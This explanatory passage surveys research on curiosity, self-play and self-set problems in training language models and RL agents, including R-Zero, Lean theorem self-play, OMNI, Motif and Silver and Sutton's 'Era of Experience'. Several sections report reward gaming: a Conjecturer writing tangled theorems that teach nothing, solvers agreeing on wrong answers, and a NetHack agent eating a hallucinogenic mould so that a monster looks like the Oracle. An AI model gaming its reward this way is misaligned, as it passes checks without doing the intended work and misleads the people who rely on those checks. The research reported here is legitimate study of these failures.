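The idea of a learner that sets its own problems is much older than language models, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Schmidhuber's PowerPlay dates from 2011, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues used the older vocabulary openly in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017). In their method, an agent called Alice does something in a simulated world, and an agent called Bob must undo it or repeat it. If they take $t_A$ and $t_B$ steps, Alice's reward is

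$$r_A = \gamma \max(0,\, t_B - t_A)$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. Bob earns more for finishing sooner. If Alice opens a door in five steps and Bob needs 20, she earns $15\gamma$, and once he can also do it in five she earns nothing and must find something else. Alice can't easily set an impossible task, because she has to carry out her part first. Python does a similar job in Absolute Zero by working out the answer before the solver sees the problem.

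### What "zero data" leaves in place

"Zero data" describes only the last stage of training, because every model in these experiments had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would produce a given ten-token program about once in $10^{47}$ tries, so it would have no valid problems to practise on. Nobody has measured how the gains depend on the amount of pretraining, but the results suggest that more pretraining helps. The gains grew with the size of the Coder models, and the Coder 7B gained more than the ordinary 7B.

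In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the verifier's two jobs: deciding which problems enter training and marking the solver's answers. Their models predicted the output of Python programs. The filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. Some solvers earned reward for correct answers, and others only for agreeing with their own other attempts. The team repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language that can't produce random or ambiguous outputs. The table gives accuracy, with ranges where two versions of the proposer's reward gave different results.

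| Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Correctness | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Correctness | Off | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Agreement | Off | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

With the filter on, the solver did nearly as well without feedback on its answers as with it. Without the filter, training on Python destroyed the model's ability even when the answers were checked by running Python, because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the machine. For Python, the quality of the problems therefore mattered more than feedback on the answers. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward makes the loop stable without a filter. This holds for ordinary code but is too strong as a general rule, since correctness rewards kept the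 model at about its starting level in the artificial language.

Solvers trained with the agreement reward failed in a different way. Attempts can agree most easily by giving the same answer to every question, and the solvers converged on answers that were unanimous but wrong. Letting 5% of the bad programs through the filter was enough to cause this. The gap between agreement and accuracy then rose from 0.16 to 0.44 during training, while test accuracy still looked good.

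R-Zero has no such filter, although it drops questions on which the attempts agree too much or too little. According to VentureBeat, 79% of its labels were correct in the first round, and the share fell in later rounds as the questions got harder.

Other systems get their grounding from search or from human examples. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer writes questions for a model that answers them by searching, so the search environment supplies information that neither model has to store. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a Challenger that is given zero to five human examples before writing each question. The examples keep it from drifting, and omitting them in some rounds leaves it free to explore.

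### Hard problems that teach nothing

Self-play can produce useless problems even when the verifier is sound. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier teams had. They used 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and started from a prover with 7 billion weights. One copy of the prover, the Conjecturer, wrote practice theorems, and another, the Solver, tried to prove both these and the original theorems.

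When the Conjecturer's reward depended only on the Solver's success rate, it learned to write long, tangled statements. The share ending in a string of alternatives ("this or that or the other") approached 100%, compared with less than 10% in the original set, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The Solver could prove many of these theorems, but proving them did little to help it with the ones it was supposed to learn.

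The remedy has two parts. The Conjecturer sees a theorem that the Solver hasn't proved yet and must write an easier one related to it. A third copy of the model, called the Guide, then scores the result for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is

$$r = r_{\text{solve}} \times r_{\text{guide}}$$

where $r_{\text{solve}}$ is zero for theorems that the Solver never proves and for the easiest 30% of the batch, and otherwise one minus the success rate. Because the two scores multiply, a theorem of ideal difficulty earns nothing if the Guide gives it zero.

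Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to their results to estimate the share of theorems each method would eventually prove. The estimate for this method was 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. The trained model also proved more of these theorems than a larger model of the same family, with 671 billion weights. The comparison favoured the trained model, which had practised on these theorems for hundreds of rounds, while the larger one had four attempts at each.

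The comparisons between versions are more informative about curiosity. A Conjecturer that never saw the unproved theorems and was rewarded only for difficulty wrote plenty of theorems at a suitable level, but the Solver did no better than it did without a Conjecturer. This version is the closest to Absolute Zero's proposer. Its results may differ from Absolute Zero's because Bailey and colleagues' model had already been through large-scale reinforcement learning in Lean, so it had fewer unused abilities for practice to bring out.

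The Guide mattered less than the link to unproved theorems. The estimated final share was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and this 1.6-point gap is not far above the 1.1 points that the researchers treat as noise. A Conjecturer with frozen weights did worse than either, because the Solver soon mastered everything the Conjecturer tended to write. Training the problem-writer may therefore matter more in long runs than Deng and colleagues' results suggest.

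People also contributed to the remedy by choosing the theorems and by writing the Guide's instructions after reading generated problems and noting what was wrong with them.

### The same problems in new words

Suppose a farm has ten animals, all chickens or rabbits, with 28 legs in total, and a car park has ten vehicles, all motorcycles or cars, with 28 wheels in total. Finding how many there are of each kind means solving the same equations in both cases, $x+y=10$ and $2x+4y=28$, so a student who can solve one problem can solve the other.

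R-Zero penalises repetition by comparing the words of questions within a batch, so it would treat these two as quite different. It also can't detect when a question repeats one from an earlier round. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that R-Zero's questions became more repetitive in both ways even as the penalty fell. Their version translates each question into a short program with neutral variable names, converts the program into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares that list with those of all earlier questions. The Challenger loses reward if a new question is too similar to any one earlier question or to the collection as a whole.

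That amounts to a novelty reward in which the skill must be new. After three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 50.7 on mathematics, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. After five rounds it reached 52.6, while R-Zero typically stalls or declines after the third.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, looked for a warning sign of such declines. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, and then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's. If $\bar\ell$ is the small model's average loss, their "learnable information gain" in round $t$ is

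$$C_t = \bar\ell(\text{round } t) - \bar\ell(\text{round } t-1)$$

R-Zero ran for 15 rounds. $C_t$ reached zero in round 3, and accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4, then fell to 28.9% by round 15. Accuracy also peaked and then fell with five other methods, and $C_t$ dropped below a set threshold one to four rounds before each peak. Stopping training when $C_t$ had stayed that low for two rounds raised the average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%.

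As an alarm it clearly works, but the name promises too much. Wang and colleagues prove that if the small model fits the previous round perfectly,

$$C_t = D_{\text{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) + H(P_t) - H(P_{t-1})$$

where $P_t$ is the distribution of the round's text, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far it has moved from the previous one, and $H$ is its randomness. A round of gibberish would raise $C_t$, since gibberish is hard to predict. And $C_t$ can be zero while the text is still changing, if it's becoming more uniform at the same time. So the quantity is closer to surprise than to learning.

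Training can also collapse when the model doesn't set its own problems. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a model on a fixed set of programming tasks with a reliable grader. In one run, its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. This failure comes from how training updates the weights, so better problems can't prevent it.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

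Lin's explanation for the early rise is that training sharpens what the pretrained model can already do. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly in terms of a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k$$

Training can make a model much more reliable overall while removing its ability to solve some problems. For example, a model might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time before training, then solve the first 90% of the time and the second never after training. Its average pass@1 would rise from 16% to 45%, but its average pass@256 would fall from over 99% to 50%.

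Yue and colleagues compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their pretrained versions in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The models trained by reinforcement learning did better when each had one attempt, but the pretrained versions overtook them when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly makes the model favour solutions it could already produce.

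Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia disagreed in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks and took measures to keep its answers varied. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the pretrained model failed no matter how many attempts it made. The two results are compatible if most reinforcement learning runs are too short or too narrow to add abilities.

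Large values of $k$ can also overstate the pretrained model's ability. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found correct solutions to hard problems, so luck doesn't explain all the correct answers.

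Bailey and colleagues' theorems are a better test, because a Lean proof is very hard to get right by luck. Their self-play method eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. But they selected these theorems for that failure, so ordinary training scored zero by definition, and a second run of it might have proved a few. It had also made 4 million attempts in total, compared with 8 million for self-play. The result is still the best evidence here that self-set problems can improve a model beyond what ordinary training achieves.

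In Wang and colleagues' long run of R-Zero, the model became worse at single attempts and its solutions became less varied between rounds 4 and 15. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem fell by almost half.

### A curiosity bonus for the solver

If training makes a model's answers too uniform, one remedy is to reward the solver for variety. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, keeps human-written problems and the usual reward for correct answers, but adds a bonus that can come from either of two sources. The first is the perplexity of the model's own answer, which is high when the answer contains tokens to which the model gave a low probability. The second is the disagreement between several estimates of how well the answer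 is going, which tends to be large in unfamiliar situations.

A bonus for perplexity alone would encourage nonsense, since random tokens are extremely unlikely under the model. The reward for correctness counteracts this, and Dai and colleagues argue that the combination discourages confident mistakes and encourages unusual correct solutions. They report scores about three points higher on AIME than the same training achieves without a bonus, which is roughly one more problem solved out of the 30 in a year's AIME.

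## Human text as a record of curiosity, and the argument for learning from experience

A language model has to learn from text that people wrote before it can write its own problems. People explored the world and wrote down what seemed worth recording, so a model trained on that text may get the results of curiosity without being curious. This is the simplest explanation of how next-token prediction could produce broad skill without a curiosity reward. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, agree that imitating people has made models competent. But they argue that useful human data is running out, and that machines will soon have to learn mainly from their own experience.

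### What a model could inherit

Findings are what a model can most easily learn from human text. Someone had to heat lead to discover that it melts at about 327 °C, but a model can get the number from its training data. This text is an incomplete record of findings, because people publish far more successes than failures.

A model could also inherit methods of inquiry. Lampinen and colleagues' causal agents learned to experiment by imitating an expert, and the Claude agents on the island tested guesses about how thrown objects move. Other models do much worse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put language-model agents into three text-based worlds with no task and up to 100 steps to explore, and counted how many important places, objects and situations each agent discovered. A single fixed model then attempted tasks using each agent's findings. The agents generally explored poorly, and the fixed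 model could do worse with findings from bad exploration than with none.

The most ambitious version of the claim is that models inherit a sense of what is interesting. This would fill a gap in the theory of curiosity, because a learner can make progress on endless tasks that aren't worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new patterns. The paper argues that nobody has found a formula that excludes such tasks, but that language models already have a usable sense of what is interesting because people write about what excites and bores them. Several research groups have tested this idea by letting a language model direct another agent's exploration.

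### How OMNI chooses what to practise

OMNI trains an agent on a large pool of tasks and keeps adjusting how often each one comes up:

1. The program regularly tests the agent and keeps two running averages of its success rate on each task. One follows recent results closely, and the other changes more slowly.
2. The gap between the two averages measures learning progress. A task on which the agent is getting worse also counts, so that it will practise what it has started to forget. The program gives extra weight to changes at low success rates, where successes are rare.
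3. A language model reads a description of the world, a list of tasks the agent already does well and some examples of good choices. It then labels the other tasks interesting or boring.
4. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.

If $q_i$ is the weight that learning progress gives to task $i$, the chance of practising it is

$$P_i = \frac{m_i q_i}{\sum_j m_j q_j}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one. Suppose the agent is improving equally fast at making a stone pickaxe and at nine versions of "collect wood" that differ only in the amount. Learning progress alone would give the pickaxe 10% of the practice. If the language model labels the other nine boring, the pickaxe gets about 99%.

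Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They used 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 repetitive variations on them, and 1,023 tasks the agent was certain to fail. The language model was GPT-3. A task counted as learned once the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting and repetitive tasks learned (of 105) | Average success on interesting tasks |
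|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| Learning progress and GPT-3 | 14 | 82 | 78% |

GPT-3's judgement clearly helped. The agent even learned more of the repetitive tasks, which it had hardly practised, presumably because an agent that is good at collecting wood can also collect seven pieces of it. But most of the improvement over choosing tasks at random came from learning progress, the measure that curiosity researchers proposed in 1991.

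The experiment is also an easy test of taste, because the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring and GPT-3 only had to recognise the distinction they had built into the list. It did this almost as well as a program that had the right answers. It also recognised tasks that differed only in wording, such as "gather wood" and "collect wood". That is useful, but recognising which unexplored question will matter is much harder.

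In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 invented tasks for an agent, such as slicing a potato with a knife, and wrote code to check whether the agent had succeeded. The agent learned more tasks this way than when a program generated them at random. The random tasks were usually too hard, so GPT-4 may have helped more by choosing feasible tasks than by choosing interesting ones.

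### Inventing whole environments

In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the language model also writes the environment. Given a few similar earlier tasks, it proposes a new one and writes the code for the simulated world and the reward. A second call to a language model checks whether the new task is interestingly different from the closest ones in the archive. A robot then trains on the tasks that pass, and if it fails one, the language model can make that task easier.

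In one run, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the judge rejected one more as uninteresting. After a robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing.

Faldor and colleagues also removed both the requests for interesting tasks and the second check. The tasks became less varied, and the system made less progress by a measure that counts new tasks the robots eventually solve. The progress result is partly circular, because a task counts only if a language model labels it interesting. The variety result doesn't have that problem, but it comes from three runs per method in which the researchers didn't train the robots and assumed they would solve every task.

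### Turning preferences into rewards

A language model can also influence an agent more directly, by supplying its reward. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a description of the agent's situation in the game Crafter and asked it what to do next. Their method, ELLM, rewards the agent when a caption of what it has just done is close enough in meaning to one of the suggestions. They had made the game harder by allowing senseless actions, such as eating a zombie, that common sense would help the agent avoid.

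The agent unlocked about six achievements per game. Agents rewarded only for novelty, including one that used random network distillation, averaged fewer than three, while an agent with a perfect list of sensible goals reached nine. Part of the gap between six and nine arose because the language model's suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent got no reward for learning to make one. An ordinary novelty reward would have applied the first time the agent made a pickaxe by accident. Du and colleagues propose adding such a reward to their own.

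Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game that describes many events in short messages. They showed pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked which was better. They then trained a small network to give each message $a$ a score $r(a)$ that reproduces these preferences:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

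A message that scores two points more than another should therefore win about 88% of comparisons. During play, the agent's reward for a message is

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{r(a)}{N(a)^\beta}$$

where $N(a)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game and $\beta$ sets how fast the reward shrinks. Messages with low scores earn nothing.

An agent trained on this reward alone got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. Klissarov and colleagues think this is because Llama 2 gives high ratings to events that usually lead to progress. "The door opens" gets a high rating before the agent has found anything behind the door, whereas a novelty reward arrives only when the agent sees something new. The agent trained on the game score rushed down into the dungeon and died early, while the agent trained on Llama 2's ratings fought more monsters and lived longer.

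The result is impressive, but the reward was less independent of the score than it seems. The messages that Llama 2 compared came from games played by agents trained on the score, and the standard prompt included a hint about good play. The agent still did well without the hint, though not as well. Llama 2 had also been tuned on human preferences after pretraining, so its preferences may not have come from text alone.

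### The curiosity that remains

Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, tested what happens when one removes either the language model or the curiosity reward. GPT-4 compared pairs of images and chose the more interesting, and a network learned to predict its choices. The agent's reward combined this with a more familiar signal:

$$r = r_{\text{interest}} + \beta\, r_{\text{disagreement}}$$

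The second term measures how much several world models differ in their predictions of what will happen next. This disagreement is a practical stand-in for information gain, because the predictions of models trained on the same experience tend to converge with enough of it. The weight $\beta$ is larger in interesting situations, so that the agent first goes somewhere promising and then tries new things there.

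In one task, the agent had to find a key and use it to open a chest. Rewarded only for interest, it fetched the key, went to the chest and stayed there, because GPT-4 rated standing at a chest with a key highly and opening the chest would have ended the game. When the agent was rewarded for both interest and disagreement, it opened the chest much more often. With disagreement alone, it picked up keys and opened things less often than with both. In a separate robot simulation, an arm rewarded only for disagreement mostly stretched itself out, while the combined reward led it to handle more of the objects on the desk.

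This is the clearest evidence on whether a language model's taste can replace curiosity, and the answer in these worlds is that it can't. Even the images that GPT-4 judged came from an agent exploring with a curiosity reward. Each of the other systems also has some protection against repetition:

| System | What the language model judges | What discourages repetition |
|---|---|---|
| OMNI | Which tasks are worth practising | Learning progress, which falls as the agent masters a task |
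| OMNI-EPIC | Whether a new environment is interesting | Comparison with an archive of earlier tasks |
| ELLM | What the agent should do next | Each goal earns a reward once per game |
| Motif | Which of two events is better | The reward shrinks each time a message repeats |
| SENSEI | Which of two images is more interesting | Disagreement, which falls as the agent learns |

The protections in ELLM and Motif are simple counting rules, so they barely qualify as curiosity. But a sense of interest inherited from human text provides little information about what a particular agent has already learned, so the system needs some way to track that.

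### Whether models choose as people do

A language model might predict what people find interesting without making the same choices itself. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a potion-brewing game. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Recipes had two or four ingredients, and some contained hints about others. A surprise test at the end covered all six potions and two new ones. Nobody had promised the players a reward for learning the recipes, so any effort to learn them was largely for its own sake.

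People explored the potions gradually and in quite different ways. Most models either found one recipe that worked and kept using it, or did surprisingly badly. Fifty runs of the same model varied much less than people did. Asking models to reason first, or to answer as a university student would, helped only a little. Most of the models date from 2025, but a later test of GPT-5.4 on the version made for people led to the same conclusion.

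Molinaro and colleagues therefore warn against using language models in place of human judgements of interest. Their experiment is compatible with OMNI's results, because OMNI's prompt told the language model to help the agent learn as many different skills as possible, whereas the potion game left the aim open. The two studies suggest that language models can apply a human standard of interest when asked to, but don't reliably do so otherwise.

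### Models as cultural technologies

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues accept the inheritance claim but draw a more sceptical conclusion from it. They regard large models as cultural technologies, like writing, printing and libraries, which pass on what people have found out. On this view, asking whether a model is an intelligent agent is a mistake, like asking whether a library is one. Children imitate too, but they also explore to find out what is true.

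Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik described an experiment on this difference in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). Participants had to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People most often associate a compass with the ruler, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children aged three to seven and adults usually chose the teapot. The language models tested did worse than people at such problems, although they were good at identifying which objects belong together.

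The models in that experiment are several generations old, and GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people need. That weakens the claim that models can only transmit existing knowledge. But Astra was also trained with reinforcement learning, so its success doesn't show that text alone was enough. Gopnik's description fits a model's pretrained weights better than it fits an agent that can run experiments and keep the results.

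### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, published in April 2025, turn the limits of inheritance into an argument about how AI should develop. Their argument has five premises:

1. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will.
2. Imitating people can make a machine competent, but new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries lie outside anything people have written.
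3. Any fixed method of generating artificial data will soon be too easy for an improving learner. The data must come from something that improves with the learner, and its own interaction with an environment does.
4. Short conversations don't let an agent adapt over time or pursue distant goals. It needs a continuous stream of experience that lasts for months or years, and ways to act other than talking to people.
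5. The agent's rewards must come from the consequences of its actions. If an expert rates an idea before anyone has tried it, the agent can't learn to produce ideas better than the expert can recognise.

Silver and Sutton call rewards that come from consequences "grounded". People can supply grounded rewards if they judge the result. For example, someone's opinion of a cake recipe is grounded if they have eaten the cake, but not if they have only read the recipe. The reward for a fitness assistant might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, in a way that changes over time based on the user's satisfaction.

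Their strongest argument against relying on inherited human knowledge is historical. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved from spirits to mechanics by making predictions and testing them. They argue that a model that can't do this would remain an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

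Curiosity has almost no part in Silver and Sutton's argument. They mention it once, in a list of older ideas from reinforcement learning, as a way to help agents discover new behaviour. Grounded rewards are mostly extrinsic, since they measure success at something a user wants, though Silver and Sutton note in a footnote that an agent might build an intrinsic reward to serve such a goal. They also cite an argument that one simple reward in a complex world may be enough to produce broad intelligence, because reaching the goal takes many skills. If so, an agent would explore when exploring helped it earn reward, as DeepMind's Adaptive Agent did in XLand.

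They do call for better methods of exploration, and admit that human data had made exploration seem less necessary. According to *Count Counts* (2025), most reinforcement learning for language models explores without direction, for example by encouraging more random answers. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) adds that researchers haven't settled what novelty means for a language model. An agent that has to go beyond human text may therefore need a curiosity reward more than today's models do, but nobody has a convincing one.

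### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof is the essay's main example. It treats mathematics as a game in which each move is a step in a proof, and a program checks whether the proof is correct. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. In 2024, AlphaProof and a second DeepMind program that solved geometry problems together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

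The number of proofs understates the human contribution. AlphaProof also included a pretrained language model, as The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* explains, so it had learned from human text before it saw any formal proofs. DeepMind said in its 2024 announcement that another language model had translated human-written problems into formal language for AlphaProof to practise on. So AlphaProof found the proofs while working mostly on material that people had supplied.

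AlphaZero needed no human games because two players making random legal moves will still finish a game, and one of them may win. Random text almost never proves anything, so human proofs may have helped AlphaProof mostly by getting it to the point where it sometimes found a proof.

Dividing the credit for AlphaProof's success between pretraining and reinforcement learning is therefore as hard as it is for other language models. If pretraining raises the chance of a correct proof from practically zero to one in a thousand, and reinforcement learning then raises it to one in two, the second stage accounts for nearly all of the visible improvement but couldn't have happened without the first. One could measure each stage's contribution by repeating the same reinforcement learning after different amounts of pretraining, but Silver and Sutton report no such experiment.

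### How the premises have held up

The claim that human data is running out is the hardest to check. Silver and Sutton say that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement. Others in the field share the concern, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who spoke of "peak data" in 2024. Later improvements in language models don't settle the question, because developers changed the data, the reinforcement learning and the amount of computation at the same time. People also keep producing new data, partly by using the models.

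Imitation can take a model beyond what any one person knows, because the model can connect a chemist's paper with a doctor's. AlphaEvolve's mathematical discoveries went further, which is evidence against the idea that a model must learn from a long stream of its own experience before it can discover anything. But AlphaEvolve relied on an evaluator, which supports Silver and Sutton's view that discovery requires feedback from outside the model.

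The self-play experiments by Bailey and colleagues are closer to what Silver and Sutton had in mind. The experiments support the premise about fixed sources of data, because the theorem-writer with frozen weights did worse than the one that kept learning. But the practice helped only when it was tied to theorems that people had chosen.

Silver and Sutton's case is weakest in fields outside mathematics and software, where gaining experience takes time. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports a discussion between Silver and two particle physicists. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said that a program could in principle learn by trial and error to control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, but one bad mistake would melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer pointed out that even harmless experiments take time and money. If each of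 AlphaProof's 100 million proofs had been a one-hour laboratory experiment, running them one after another would have taken more than 11,000 years. Silver agreed that reinforcement learning suits areas where mistakes are small, and he and Sutton acknowledge in their essay that real-world trials may limit how fast AI improves.

Grounded rewards can also go wrong, as happened in Motif. In one NetHack task, the agent had to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon. The environment itself supplied the reward by checking whether the Oracle was next to the agent. With Motif's reward added, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mould, which causes hallucinations, and then wait until another monster looked like the Oracle. The agent trained on the environment's reward alone never found this trick. Silver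 and Sutton propose adjusting the reward when people object to such failures, which works only if people notice them in time.

### What evolution supplied

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known reply to Sutton in October 2025. Sutton often points to animals, which learn from experience without a corpus of text. Karpathy answered that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra runs soon after birth, too early to have learned how by trial and error, so evolution must have built in most of that ability. Engineers can't rerun evolution, and he called pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give a machine a starting point.

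AlphaProof fits this reply well, because its own experience became useful only after it had learned from people. Karpathy's point is therefore a stronger objection to starting without human data than to Silver and Sutton's essay, which keeps human data as a starting point and says that experience and human data "are not exact opposites".

Pretraining also differs from evolution in that evolution gave animals the curiosity drive itself, which is why hungry rats will explore a new space before they eat. Pretraining instead gives a model an enormous number of descriptions of what curious people did and found. Those may be enough to make it explore when a task or prompt calls for it, but the potion game suggests they don't reliably make it explore otherwise.

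Sutton has continued to argue for learning from experience, including in a talk presented in Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about one billion dollars in its first funding round, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026). In his 2025 talk in Heidelberg, Silver illustrated learning from experience with a video of a baby picking up toys, turning them over and putting them down. Developmental roboticists had also used infants as their model in arguing for curiosity rewards. The video fits their theory better than it fits the grounded rewards in Silver and Sutton's essay, because a baby playing with toys has no exam result or heart rate to improve.
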